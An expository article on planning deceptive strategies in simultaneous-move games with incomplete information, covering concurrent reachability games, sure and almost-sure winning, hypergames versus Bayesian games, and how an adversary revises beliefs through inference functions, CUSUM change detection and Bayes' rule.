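# Planning to deceive an adversary in simultaneous-move games with incomplete information

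## Simultaneous-move games and what one player may not know

Deceptive planning is the problem of choosing a plan against an opponent who lacks some fact about the situation. For example, a robot has to reach one of several rooms while a second robot tries to block it without knowing which one. Or a network defender runs decoy machines among the real ones, and an intruder cannot tell them apart. The player who holds the private information is the *agent*, or player 1. The player who lacks it and tries to stop the agent is the *adversary*, or player 2. The aim is to predict what the adversary will do given what it does not know, find the plan that best exploits this, and measure how much the agent gains compared with facing an adversary who knows everything.

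The subject draws on game theory, which has studied private information since the 1960s, and formal synthesis, the branch of computer science that constructs controllers along with a proof that they meet their specification. *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) combined the two for players who move at the same time. The adversary in this work knows that it does not know the agent's task and tries to infer it from what it sees. Several theorems about deception on graphs concern turn-based games, in which only one player moves at each state, and some of them fail when both players choose at once.

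### Concurrent games

A *concurrent game* consists of a finite set of states S, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule, and a set of target states T. At each state s, the agent picks an action a₁ and the adversary picks an action a₂, simultaneously and independently. The transition rule gives a probability distribution P(· | s, a₁, a₂) from which the next state is drawn, and the players then choose again. The agent wants the play to reach T eventually, and the adversary wants to prevent this. de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, worked out the basic theory of this model. In their terms, a concurrent game is *deterministic* if each pair of actions leads to exactly one next state, and *turn-based* if at every state at most one player has more than one action available.

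A strategy specifies what a player does after each history of play. A deterministic strategy assigns a single action to each history. A *mixed strategy* assigns probabilities to the available actions, and the player draws an action from them each round. A strategy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. In the model of de Alfaro and colleagues, a history records the states visited; Li and colleagues also include the actions. The difference matters because an adversary who sees only states learns less about the agent.

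The smallest interesting example has a single decision. An agent must get past a guard by route L or route R, and the guard can cover only one. Neither sees the other's choice until both have committed. The entries below are the agent's chances of getting through.

| | Guard covers L | Guard covers R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes L | 0 | 1 |
| Agent takes R | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent takes L with probability p and the guard covers L with probability q. The agent gets through with probability

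p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = ½ − 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

At p = ½ the last term vanishes, and the agent gets through half the time whichever route the guard covers. At any other p the guard can do better by covering the more likely route. For example, an agent that takes L 70% of the time gets through only 30% of the time against a guard who always covers L. Similarly, if the guard favors one route, the agent can do better by taking the other. So both choose each route with probability ½, and the agent succeeds with probability ½.

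If the players in the two-route game take turns and the second sees the first's choice, the agent never gets through when it commits first and always gets through when the guard does. De Alfaro and colleagues proved that from each state of any deterministic turn-based game with a target set, either the agent can force a win or the adversary can always stop it from winning, and randomising does not change this. They used a one-round game with the same payoffs as the two-route game to show that this result does not hold when the players move simultaneously.

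A deterministic strategy is a function of the history, which the adversary also sees. For any such function, some adversary strategy counters it at every step, and a guarantee has to hold against *all* adversary strategies, even those an adversary is unlikely to find. A mixed strategy chooses the action at random during the round, so the adversary can't work it out in advance from the history.

### How certain is a win?

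The agent has an even chance in a single round, but repetition can improve it. In a game that de Alfaro and colleagues call left-or-right, player 1 throws a snowball at the left or right window of a house while player 2 stands behind one of them. A miss leads to another round. If player 1 follows a deterministic sequence of throws, player 2 can avoid every one by always standing at the other window. If player 1 instead tosses a coin before each throw, player 2 avoids being hit for n rounds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The snowball therefore hits eventually with probability one, although an endless run of misses remains possible.

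Hence the need for separate standards of winning:

- *Sure winning*: the agent has a strategy under which every possible play reaches the target, whatever the adversary does.
- *Almost-sure winning*: the agent has a strategy that reaches the target with probability one, whatever the adversary does.
- *Limit-sure winning*: for every ε > 0, the agent has a strategy that reaches the target with probability greater than 1 − ε, whatever the adversary does.

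The left-or-right game distinguishes sure from almost-sure winning. De Alfaro and colleagues use another snowball game, hide-or-run, to distinguish almost-sure from limit-sure winning. Player 1 is crouching behind a hill and wants to get home, and player 2 has one snowball. Each round, player 1 hides or runs, and player 2 waits or throws. Player 1 gets home if he runs while player 2 waits, but he gets wet and loses if he runs as player 2 throws. If player 2 throws while player 1 hides, the snowball is gone and player 1 can walk home.

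Suppose player 1 runs with a small probability p each round. If player 2 never throws, he runs sooner or later and gets home. If she throws in some round, he is running in that round with probability p. So he gets home with probability at least 1 − p, and he can make p as small as he likes, but no strategy gets him home with probability 1 against every opponent. If he never runs, he stays behind the hill forever against an opponent who waits. Otherwise, there is a first round in which he runs with positive probability, and an opponent who throws in exactly that round hits him with positive probability.

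In deterministic turn-based games, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide, so a theorem about sure winning also holds for winning with probability one. In turn-based games with chance moves, almost-sure and limit-sure winning still coincide, but sure winning can be harder. For example, a player who may flip a coin until it lands heads will succeed with probability one, but not on every possible play. In concurrent games all three standards can differ even without chance moves, since both snowball games are deterministic. A claim that deception lets an agent "win" a concurrent game is therefore incomplete without the standard of winning.

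To find the states from which the agent surely wins, an algorithm starts with the target set and repeatedly adds every state where the agent has an action that leads into the current set whatever the adversary does, until there are no more to add. For almost-sure winning, de Alfaro and colleagues find the states where the adversary can keep the play away from the target forever, and forbid the agent any action that might lead there. With fewer actions left to the agent, the adversary may be able to do this from more states, so they repeat the step. In hide-or-run, the adversary can keep the play away from the target once it reaches "wet", so the algorithm forbids running. An opponent who waits can then keep the player behind the hill forever, so the algorithm rules out the hill as a winning state too. The first algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the game, and the second takes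 time proportional to at most the square of that size.

The standards also differ in how long the agent may have to wait. A sure win takes at most as many rounds as the game has states. An almost-sure win takes a finite expected number of rounds, which is two in left-or-right. A limit-sure win has no such bound. The runner's expected wait against a patient opponent is 1/p rounds, which grows without limit as he lowers p to play safer.

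### Values, predictions and longer tasks

Often the agent cannot get near certainty, and what matters is the probability of success. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing its own alone. In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the agent the same payoff, the *value* of the game. For reaching a target it is

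v(s) = sup over π₁ of inf over π₂ of Pr(the play from s reaches T),

the best probability that the agent can guarantee, or at least approach. The two-route game has value ½. The word "approach" covers hide-or-run, which has value 1 although no strategy achieves it, so that game has no exact equilibrium. Li and colleagues write the equilibrium as a maximum over the agent's strategies, which presumes that a best one exists. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, allow a discount factor γ, so that success after t rounds counts for only γᵗ. With γ below one, waiting has a price, and every finite game has an optimal strategy.

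A *Markov decision process* is what remains of a game when only one player has choices to make. Chance still decides where each action leads. The best achievable probability of success then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), with V = 1 on the target,

and some deterministic strategy attains it. A game collapses into a Markov decision process as soon as the agent has a fixed prediction of the adversary's behaviour. If the agent knows that the guard covers L seven times in ten, it should take R every time, and it gets through with probability 0.7. It has no further use for the coin. Much of deceptive planning relies on this reduction, and the weak point comes along with it: an agent that always takes R gets through with probability zero once the guard has noticed. Li and colleagues accept that their method stands or falls with the match between the predicted and the real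 opponent, and add a test that runs during play to detect a mismatch.

Real tasks seldom consist of reaching a single target. "Fetch the key, then reach the exit" requires two steps in order, and engineers write such tasks in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The key task becomes ◇(key ∧ ◇exit), where ◇ means "eventually". Li and colleagues consider only formulas that a finite stretch of play can satisfy, whatever happens afterwards. Each such formula has an equivalent finite automaton, which tracks progress through the task. Here it has three states: no key yet, key in hand, and task done. If the planner pairs every state of the original game with a state of the automaton, the task becomes reaching a pair marked "task done", so the theory of target sets applies again. An adversary who sees every move on the map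 but does not know the formula may not know how much of the task the agent has completed.

### Not knowing the game and not seeing it

Suppose the guard knows all the routes and what the agent is after, but fog hid the agent's earlier movements. She has *imperfect information*, because she knows the game but has not observed everything that happened in it. Suppose instead that the air is clear but nobody has told her about a third route. She has *incomplete information*, because she doesn't know part of the game itself. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Bayesian Games* draw the distinction in its traditional, narrower form, defining incomplete information as uncertainty about payoffs and imperfect information as uncertainty about previous actions. The founding paper on the topic, Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* (1967), already used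 the wider notion of incomplete information, which covers uncertainty about payoffs, about the strategies available to the players, and about what the others know.

Simultaneous moves already involve some imperfect information. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, draw such a game as a tree in which one player moves first and the other then moves without knowing what the first player did. The guard in the two-route game is in the second player's position, though she knows the rules, the stakes and the odds.

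Harsanyi also turned incomplete information into imperfect information by adding a player, "nature", that moves first and draws the hidden fact at random. Only the agent sees the draw. The result is a *Bayesian game*, which requires the adversary to assign probabilities to a list of possibilities. Shi and colleagues object that in many deceptions the list is not public knowledge. They instead use a *hypergame*, a model in which each player has its own version of the game.

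Shi and colleagues distinguish *intention deception*, where the adversary is wrong about the agent's goal, from *capability deception*, where the adversary does not know all of the agent's actions or sensors. The agent can also hide a feature of the environment, such as a trap or a blocked road. The two-route game shows how much the benefit of hiding something can depend on which of these is hidden.

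If only the exit behind R is useful to the agent, a guard who knows this always covers R, and the agent never gets through. A guard who thinks either exit would do picks a route at random, so an agent that takes R gets through half the time. The agent's chances are the same in each case if the secret is instead a rockfall on L. If the agent has a third route, a guard who knows about it covers one of the three at random, and the agent gets through with probability ⅔. If she doesn't know about it, the agent takes that route and always gets through. A hidden camera that shows where the guard is standing also lets the agent through every time, but keeping the camera secret gains the agent nothing. The guard can cover only one route, so the agent would still get through if she knew about the camera.

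### What counts as deception

In these cases the agent profits from a mistake that the guard had already made and that the agent did nothing to cause. In *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000) distinguished two ways a player can improve its prospects, and most later work keeps this distinction. The player can take an action that moves the game to a more favourable state, or one that makes the opponent falsely believe that the game is in another state and act on that belief to the player's advantage. The second is a deception move, and in their account it requires an opponent who cannot see the whole state of the game.

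Hespanha and colleagues start with an example that closely resembles the two-route game. A defender distributes three units between two targets, and an attacker, who sees nothing, strikes one of them. The attacker's loss is 0 at an undefended target, 1 at a target with all three units, and c₁ or c₂ at a target with one or two. An attacker who tosses a coin faces an average loss of ½ if the defender puts all three units at one target, and (c₁ + c₂)/2 if the defender splits them two and one. The defender picks the larger, which is the value of the game. Both players randomise, but Hespanha and colleagues find "no role for deception" because the attacker has no observations that anyone could falsify. Deception becomes possible once the defender can leave a unit uncamouflaged for the attacker to find.

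Hespanha's chapter *Application and Value of Deception* adds an exception for opponents with limited computing power. Even when they can see the whole board, players who can search only N moves ahead can be tricked into a move that looks good over those N moves but turns out badly later. Human players beat early chess computers this way.

Researchers disagree about whether randomising counts as deception. One example is *moving target defence*, which randomly changes a network's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date, and which is often modelled as a mixed strategy. Pawlick and colleagues count it as deception because they define deception broadly, as either creating a false belief or preventing a true one, and they place moving target defence in the second category. The survey *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019) distinguishes it from deception because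 it does not spread false information. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, call randomisation merely a form of unpredictability. Their standard of honest play is a fixed mixed strategy that the player announces in advance, and the "deception bonus" is how much more a player can earn than with the best such announcement. The agent in the two-route game easily meets this standard, since it could tell the guard about the coin and lose nothing.

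Philosophers have also debated the broad definition. It matches one of seven discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, which then raises the objection that someone kept from learning a fact is ignorant rather than mistaken. The objection is reasonable in the two-route game because the guard, though she does not know which route the agent will take, correctly believes that both are equally likely.

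Things are less clear when the player who randomises also has a secret and the opponent sees what it does. For Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, a message or visible action is deceptive if it leaves the observer's beliefs further from the truth than another available one would have. Imagine that the agent's goal lies behind L or R with equal probability, and that the guard first sees it make one of two preparatory moves, x or y. An agent bound for R always makes move y. An agent bound for L tosses a coin between x and y. By Bayes' rule, a guard who sees y should believe in L with probability

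(½ · ½) / (½ · ½ + ½ · 1) = ⅓,

whereas after x she would be certain of L. An L-bound agent that makes move y has deceived her on Sobel's definition, although she knows its strategy and has reasoned without error. Sobel remarks that mixed equilibria of zero-sum games are typically deceptive in this sense when an informed player's action is visible to the other. Bluffing in poker fits the description. Ahmadi and colleagues would not count it, because a player can announce its bluffing frequency, keep to it, and still do as well as the game allows.

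The stricter usage helps in planning against an adversary who lacks some fact, because the value of the game with complete information already includes everything an agent can guarantee by being unpredictable. Anything the agent earns above that value comes from the adversary's ignorance or other mistakes.

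## Two ways to represent the adversary's ignorance

A guard who has never heard of a third route chooses where to stand based on the game she thinks she is in, so the agent needs a model of that game to predict her choice. A hypergame represents her as believing one mistaken version of the game, whereas a Bayesian game represents her as weighing several possible versions, including the true one.

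### Hypergames and their levels

Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977. Each player i has a *perceptual game* Gᵢ, made up of the players, actions and preferences as i sees them, and the perceptual games need not agree. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know that scissors is allowed, and compares it to a classic hypergame analysis of the fall of France. *Hypergames* (Bennett, 1980) added higher-order perceptions, which are players' views about each other's views.

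Later work sorts hypergames by level:

- *Level 0*: an ordinary game, which all the players see in the same way.
- *Level 1*: the players see different games, and none of them realises it.
- *Level 2*: at least one player knows that another sees a different game.

We can illustrate the levels with the earlier case in which the agent has a hidden third route, H. Let G₁ be the true game, in which the agent has three routes and the guard can cover any one of them, and let G₂ be the game with only L and R.

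At level 0, both players know about H and choose evenly among the three routes, so the agent gets through with probability ⅔. At level 1, the guard plays G₂ and chooses evenly between L and R. The agent has H but assumes the guard knows about it, so it still takes each route a third of the time. It always gets through on H and half the time on L or R, so its overall probability is ⅓ · 1 + ⅔ · ½ = ⅔. At level 2, the agent knows the guard is playing G₂, so it takes H and always gets through.

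The guard makes the same mistake at levels 1 and 2, but the agent can exploit it only at level 2, where the agent knows about it. This is why level 2 is the standard model of deception. The level-1 hypergame is HG¹ = ⟨G₁, G₂⟩, and the level-2 hypergame is HG² = ⟨HG¹, G₂⟩. At level 2, the agent sees both games, and the adversary sees only her own. *Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020), which studies turn-based games, points out that no higher level is needed when only one side is mistaken and the other knows it. A third level would be needed if, for example, the guard had her own theory about what the agent thinks she knows.

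The adversary can be wrong about any part of the game. In *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021), the adversary knows the true map and target but not the agent's secret moves. Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues instead model an adversary who is wrong only about the labels on states, such as an intruder who mistakes a decoy machine for a real one. Both papers are about turn-based games. Li and colleagues study concurrent games in which the adversary is wrong about the agent's task. The true game is G(φ₁), where φ₁ is the agent's formula, and the adversary plays G(x), where x is her hypothesis about φ₁.

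### What a player with the wrong game will do

A hypergame also needs a rule for predicting behaviour. The usual one is *subjective rationalizability*, which requires each player to respond optimally within the game as that player perceives it. Li and colleagues define it for level-2 concurrent games with mixed strategies. Write uᵢʲ for player i's payoff as player j perceives it. The planner first solves the adversary's game, by finding strategies π₁° and π₂* such that

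u₂²(π₁°, π₂*) ≥ u₂²(π₁°, π₂) for every π₂, and

u₁²(π₁°, π₂*) ≥ u₁²(π₁, π₂*) for every π₁.

Here π₂* is what the adversary will do, and π₁° is what she expects from the agent. The planner then looks for the agent's best response to π₂* in the true game, a strategy π₁* with

u₁¹(π₁*, π₂*) ≥ u₁¹(π₁, π₂*) for every π₁.

In the hidden-route example, π₂* and π₁° are both coin tosses between L and R, and π₁* is to take H. π₁* need not resemble π₁°, so the agent's actual play can surprise the adversary.

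The two conditions on the adversary's game make (π₁°, π₂*) a Nash equilibrium of it. Sasaki (2014), in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames*, proposed the concept in a weaker form. There, a player's action must be a best response to the action she expects from her opponent, which must itself be a best response to what she thinks the opponent expects of her, and so on without end. The regress becomes manageable if at some level a player thinks everyone sees the game the same way, which Sasaki calls *inside common knowledge*. He proved that the subjectively rationalizable actions at that level are the ordinary *rationalizable* ones. To find these, one repeatedly removes every action that is not a best response to any combination of the remaining ones.

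In the two-route game, this rules out no action. The guard may cover L because she expects the agent to take L. She may expect that because she thinks the agent expects her to cover R, believing that she expects it to take R, and so on. An agent with a hidden route can still use H wherever she stands. But an agent that secretly needs the exit behind R has an even chance only if the guard tosses a coin. Sasaki's definition also allows her to cover R every time, in which case the agent never gets through.

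In a zero-sum game, it is reasonable to expect the guard to toss a coin, because that is the only strategy that holds the agent to ½ in the game the guard believes in, whatever the agent does. The equilibrium prediction is harder to justify in other games. Sasaki gives an example with deterministic choices in which the equilibrium analysis leads player i to an action with a payoff of 1. The opponent has two other rationalizable actions, and i could have received a payoff of 3 against either of them.

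### Types and a common prior

Harsanyi started from the problem of endless expectations. Suppose that two players do not know each other's payoffs. Player 1's choice then depends on what it believes about player 2's payoffs. It also depends on what it thinks player 2 believes about its own payoffs, on what it thinks player 2 thinks it believes, and so on. A model that sets all this out needs probability distributions over probability distributions, without end. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*, he replaced the whole sequence with a single distribution:

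1. Everything private about player i goes into one variable, the player's *type* tᵢ. It covers the player's payoffs and what the player knows about the others.
2. Before play begins, chance draws all the types from a joint distribution p, the *common prior*, which every player knows.
3. Each player sees only its own type and works out the probabilities of the other's by Bayes' rule, p(t₂ | t₁) = p(t₁, t₂) / Σ p(t₁, t), where the sum runs over player 2's possible types t.

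All the players now know the rules of this larger game, so their information is imperfect but no longer incomplete. Higher-order beliefs need no separate treatment, because anyone who knows p can calculate them. In Harsanyi's example, neither of two competing firms knows the other's costs or how much the other has learned about its own. Four random draws represent this uncertainty, two for the firms' finances and two for what each firm has learned about its rival.

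A strategy sᵢ in a Bayesian game specifies what player i does for each of its types. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type of every player maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. For player 1, this means that for each type t₁ the choice s₁(t₁) maximises

Σ p(t₂ | t₁) · u₁(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂), t₁, t₂), summed over t₂.

The condition also applies to types that chance did not draw. The adversary has to consider what an agent with a different secret would have done, because she might be facing one. Games with many rounds need a stronger condition, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also covers the beliefs players form during play.

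### The hidden route as a Bayesian game

Now suppose the guard knows that route H may exist. The agent has H with probability q and otherwise has only L and R. The agent knows whether H is available, but the guard knows only q. She can cover any one of the three routes.

Suppose first that she ignores H and tosses a coin between L and R. An agent with H will then always take it, and an agent without H may as well toss a coin too. From the guard's point of view, the agent takes H with probability q, and each of the other routes with probability (1 − q)/2. She is right to ignore H as long as

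q < (1 − q)/2, that is, q < ⅓.

Below ⅓, the guard behaves exactly as if she had never heard of H, even though she knows it may exist. An agent with H always gets through, and one without it gets through half the time.

Above ⅓, she would do better to cover H. But if she always covered H, the agent would never use it. So she covers H with probability h, and L and R with probability (1 − h)/2 each. An agent with H gets through with probability 1 − h if it takes H, and with probability (1 + h)/2 if it takes either of the others. If h were below ⅓, the agent would always take H, and the guard would want to cover H every time. If h were above ⅓, the agent would never take H, and she would gain nothing by covering it. So h = ⅓, and the agent gets through with probability ⅔ on any route.

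For the guard to be willing to randomise like this, all three routes must look equally likely to her. An agent with H must therefore take it with probability 1/(3q), so that the overall probability of H being used is q · 1/(3q) = ⅓, and otherwise choose evenly between L and R. The agent takes H with probability ⅔ when q = ½, and with probability ⅓ when q = 1 and the route is no longer secret.

| What the guard knows | How often she covers H | Success of an agent with H | Success of an agent without H |
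|---|---|---|---|
| Has never heard of H | Never | 1 | ½ |
| H exists with probability q < ⅓ | Never | 1 | ½ |
| H exists with probability q > ⅓ | ⅓ of the time | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Whether the agent has H | ⅓ of the time if it does, otherwise never | ⅔ | ½ |

An agent with H gains ⅓ from secrecy when q is below ⅓ and nothing when q is above it. A guard who puts the chance at 30% is therefore as easy to fool as one who has never thought of H, but secrecy gives the agent no advantage against a guard who puts it at 40%. Above the threshold, the agent without H benefits instead. It gets through two times in three rather than one in two, because the guard spends a third of her time guarding a route that does not exist.

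The gain from privacy, averaged over both kinds of agent, is q/3 below the threshold and (1 − q)/6 above it. It peaks at 1/9 when q is ⅓. The gain is small when H is very unlikely, because there is seldom a secret to exploit, and also when H is nearly certain, because the adversary already expects it.

### Translating one model into the other

From the table, the hypergame appears to be a special case in which the guard's q is zero and the agent has the route anyway. Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, made this precise for level-1 hypergames. If an action is missing from a player's view of the game, they add it back and give whoever uses it a payoff of minus infinity. If a player is missing, they add that player back with a single action, "non-participation". The views then differ only in their payoffs. Each view becomes a type, and each type is certain that everyone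 else shares its view. For example, if one player thinks the game is prisoner's dilemma and the other thinks it is chicken, the result is a Bayesian game with two types per player. Sasaki and Kijima (2016), in *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, extended the method to hypergames of any level.

Three types are enough to represent the hidden route at level 2: the real agent with H, the guard, and an agent without H that exists only in the guard's mind. The guard is certain that she faces the imaginary agent, and in that game both players choose by coin toss. The real agent knows this and takes H. No common prior can produce these beliefs, because the guard assigns probability zero to an agent that is certainly there. Harsanyi extended his theory to players whose beliefs do not come from one shared distribution, and Part II of his paper has a section on exploiting an opponent's erroneous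 beliefs.

Sasaki and Kijima proved that the two models give the same predictions. In the 2012 paper, an outcome is a *hyper Nash equilibrium* if each player's action belongs to some equilibrium of that player's own perceptual game. These are exactly the outcomes that the players' actual types produce in some Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the translated game. The 2016 paper proves the same correspondence for subjectively rationalizable actions. Both theorems cover only deterministic choices, though the two models also agree in the hidden-route example, which uses mixed strategies. Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima added mixed strategies to hypergames in *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games*. Some Bayesian games, such as one with a guard whose q = ½, cannot be translated back into these hypergames, because each player in them is certain of a single picture of the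 game.

The match also holds for only a single round. Suppose the guard sees the agent use H. In the translated game, she believed that this action would give the agent a payoff of negative infinity. Sasaki and Kijima observe that a player who had really never thought of an action would learn something new from seeing it, and might well conclude that the action is a good one. Bayes' rule cannot lead the guard to that conclusion, because no evidence raises a probability of zero. The modeler has to specify separately how she revises her beliefs.

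Some hypergame concepts have no Bayesian equivalent. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, studied cases in which players keep their mistaken views after seeing the game's outcome. The corresponding solution, a *stable* hyper Nash equilibrium, is an outcome that is an equilibrium in every player's perceptual game. (Trencsenyi and colleagues call this stricter condition "hypergame Nash equilibrium".) The 2012 paper reports that existing Bayesian concepts do not capture it. Taking H can never be part of such an outcome, because H does not appear in the guard's game.

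### Choosing between them

The best argument for hypergames is that people fail to think of things. A Bayesian guard has H on her list, even if she considers it very unlikely. *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* distinguishes games with unawareness from Harsanyi's because an unaware player may be unable even to conceive of some part of the game. Kulkarni and Fu prefer hypergames partly because deception often exploits this unawareness. Like Shi and colleagues, they also object that Harsanyi's method makes the set of possible types common knowledge, a requirement they call "consistency of priors". Harsanyi's paper instead uses "consistency" to mean that all the players' beliefs derive from one distribution. Sasaki and Kijima's translation doesn't require consistency in Harsanyi's sense, but it still requires a list of types that everyone knows, so giving up the common prior doesn't answer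 the objection to the list.

How much this matters depends on the model's purpose. Sasaki and Kijima think an outside analyst can safely calculate *as if* the players knew the list, as long as the analyst wants only the equilibria that the two models share. A planner who wants to know what the guard will do after a surprise can't make that assumption.

Kulkarni and Fu also argue that hypergames take less computation to solve. The planner needs the solutions of only a few perceptual games, whereas a Bayesian equilibrium requires best responses for every belief that the players could reach. Sasaki and Kijima make a similar point, since their general translation creates infinitely many types, one for each view of a view. This overstates the difference for a single round. The hidden-route example needs three types when translated from the hypergame, and the version with q also needs three, two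 for the agent and one for the guard. The argument is more convincing for long games, where a Bayesian adversary's beliefs change with every move and the agent's strategy must account for all of them. A hypergame planner with a fixed prediction of the adversary only has to solve a Markov decision process.

The price is that the adversary in a level-2 hypergame never suspects anything and so never takes precautions. Everything rests on the agent being right about that. If the guard has in fact anticipated H, an agent that always takes it never gets through, whereas an agent that chooses evenly among the three routes gets through with probability ⅔ against any guard. A variant that Trencsenyi and colleagues describe, the *hypergame normal form*, offers the agent some protection. The agent gives probabilities to several strategies that the opponent might use, and scores each of its own plans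 by

(1 − g) · (expected payoff against the predicted opponent) + g · (worst-case payoff),

where g is its "fear of being outguessed". If the agent predicts a guard who is unaware of H, always taking H scores 1 − g and the even mixture scores ⅔. The secret route is the better plan only if g is below ⅓.

This makes the agent more careful, but it does not help the guard. The adversary in Li and colleagues' model is less naive, because she knows that she does not know the agent's task. Their definition lets her hypothesis x be a probability distribution over formulas, and she then averages payoffs over that distribution. This resembles a Bayesian game, except that their equation pairs a single agent strategy with all the formulas, so she in effect pictures an agent that does not know its own goal. In a Bayesian game, she would expect agents with different goals to behave differently.

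A Bayesian guard does take precautions, but the planner has to know how suspicious she is. In the example, the prediction changes completely at q = ⅓, and the agent has no obvious way to find out whether her q is above or below that. If her q is 40% and the agent believes it is 20%, the agent will take H every time and expect to succeed every time. It will get through two times in three if she plays her equilibrium strategy, and never if she has worked out that it always takes H.

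For a revised version of their survey of hypergame research, Trencsenyi and colleagues started from 380 search results from April 2026 and kept the 49 papers in which a hypergame shapes, or could shape, an agent's own decisions. Of these, 36 use multi-level hypergames, 11 use the hypergame normal form, and two combine them. Cybersecurity is the largest field of application. Nearly half the papers are purely theoretical. Of the 15 that the survey classes as practical, nine use simplified versions, such as perceptual games without the full hierarchy of views. A group of co-authors around Kulkarni and Fu, including Li, wrote 11 of the 49 papers, so the preference for hypergames in deceptive planning on graphs is due in large part to one research programme. The survey's tables list only one of the 49 as a Bayesian multi-level hypergame, in which agents have subjective views of the game but use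 Bayesian reasoning to choose their actions.

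## How the adversary revises its picture during play

In a game with many rounds, the adversary watches the agent and can correct her mistakes. The agent therefore has to predict how her picture of the game will change, as well as how she will act on it. Li and colleagues represent these changes with an *inference function* η. Its inputs are the adversary's current hypothesis x and the history h of play so far, and its output is a new hypothesis

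x′ = η(x, h).

After each update, the adversary in their model solves the game that x′ describes and plays her strategy for that game. She acts as if she will not revise x′ again. The definition does not specify η, and researchers have chosen it in several ways.

### Adding actions to a list

In the turn-based games of Kulkarni and Fu, the hypothesis is a set X of actions that the adversary thinks the agent has. When the agent uses an action a, the adversary replaces X with a new set η(X, a), which includes a and may also include related actions. In their example, she believes that the agent can climb one or two stairs at a time. If it then jumps five, she can infer that it can also jump three or four.

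With this rule, unlike Bayes' rule, the adversary can account for an action she had never considered, but only if she sees it. In the concurrent games of Shi and colleagues, she sees only the states and her own moves, so she could miss a hidden action if it leads to a state that a known action could also have reached.

The rule also ignores how often the agent takes each action. A guard who expects a coin toss between L and R learns nothing from an agent that takes R 90 times in 100, because R was already on her list. An action the agent has not used stays off the list unless a related action reveals it, so the agent can save it for the decisive moment.

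### Detecting a change in behaviour

An adversary who tracks frequencies can notice that familiar actions are turning up at the wrong rate. A standard tool for this is the *cumulative-sum* (CUSUM) score, which compares the behaviour she expects, x₀, with an alternative, x. After each new observation yₖ, she updates the score by

Zₖ = max{0, Zₖ₋₁ + ln [Pr(yₖ | x) / Pr(yₖ | x₀)]}, starting from Z₀ = 0,

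and she concludes that the agent's behaviour has changed once the score reaches a threshold c.

Suppose she expects the agent to go left with probability 0.8, and the alternative is a probability of 0.2. Each move to the right is four times as likely under the alternative, so it adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the score. Each move to the left subtracts 1.39, but the score can't fall below zero. If the threshold is 2 and the score starts at zero, one move to the right doesn't raise the alarm, but two in a row do, because they bring the score to 2.77.

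The floor at zero keeps a long stretch of normal play from hiding a later change. Without it, 100 moves to the left would lower the score to −139, and an agent that then moved right every time would go undetected for another 100 rounds.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The averages for this example are as follows.

| Threshold | Rounds until a false alarm, if nothing has changed | Rounds until detection, after a change |
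|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 560 | 6.1 |

From each row to the next, false alarms become at least four times rarer and the delay grows by only about 1.6 rounds. This tradeoff seems to favor the adversary, unless the agent needs only a few rounds to win.

An agent that knows the rule can also choose the order of its moves. If it alternates between right and left, the score goes back and forth between 1.39 and 0 and never reaches 2, although the agent goes right half the time instead of a fifth of the time. If it chose each move by tossing a fair coin, it would set off the alarm after six rounds on average.

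Li and colleagues give the adversary a separate score for each hypothesis about the agent's goal. When one score crosses the threshold, she adopts that hypothesis, discards the history up to then, and starts again. Shi and colleagues use a single alternative, the agent's best strategy in the true game, which includes the hidden action. Their adversary calculates how likely each new state is under the two strategies. If a hidden action takes the agent to a state that no known action could reach, the probability under x₀ is zero and the score immediately passes any threshold.

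The weakness is that the adversary must know the alternative in advance. Shi and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic when the alternative involves an action she has never heard of. They use it to model an unusually well-informed opponent, against whom the agent can plan cautiously. They also distinguish noticing that something is wrong from learning what it is, and do not specify how she behaves in between.

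### Bayes' rule over types

In a Bayesian game, the adversary starts with a probability for each type of agent and updates it by Bayes' rule. With two types, the update is easiest to follow in odds:

new odds = old odds × Pr(observation | type B) / Pr(observation | type A).

Suppose type A goes left with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.2, and the adversary initially gives B a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. One move to the right multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, which raises the adversary's belief in B to 31%. A second raises it to 64% and a third to 88%. A move to the left then brings it back to 64%.

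Each move changes the log odds by ln 4, the same amount as in the CUSUM score, but the log odds have no floor. If the agent starts with ten moves to the left, ten moves to the right only bring the adversary's belief back to 10%. This updating is correct if each type plays the same way throughout, but it makes her slow to catch an agent that switches partway.

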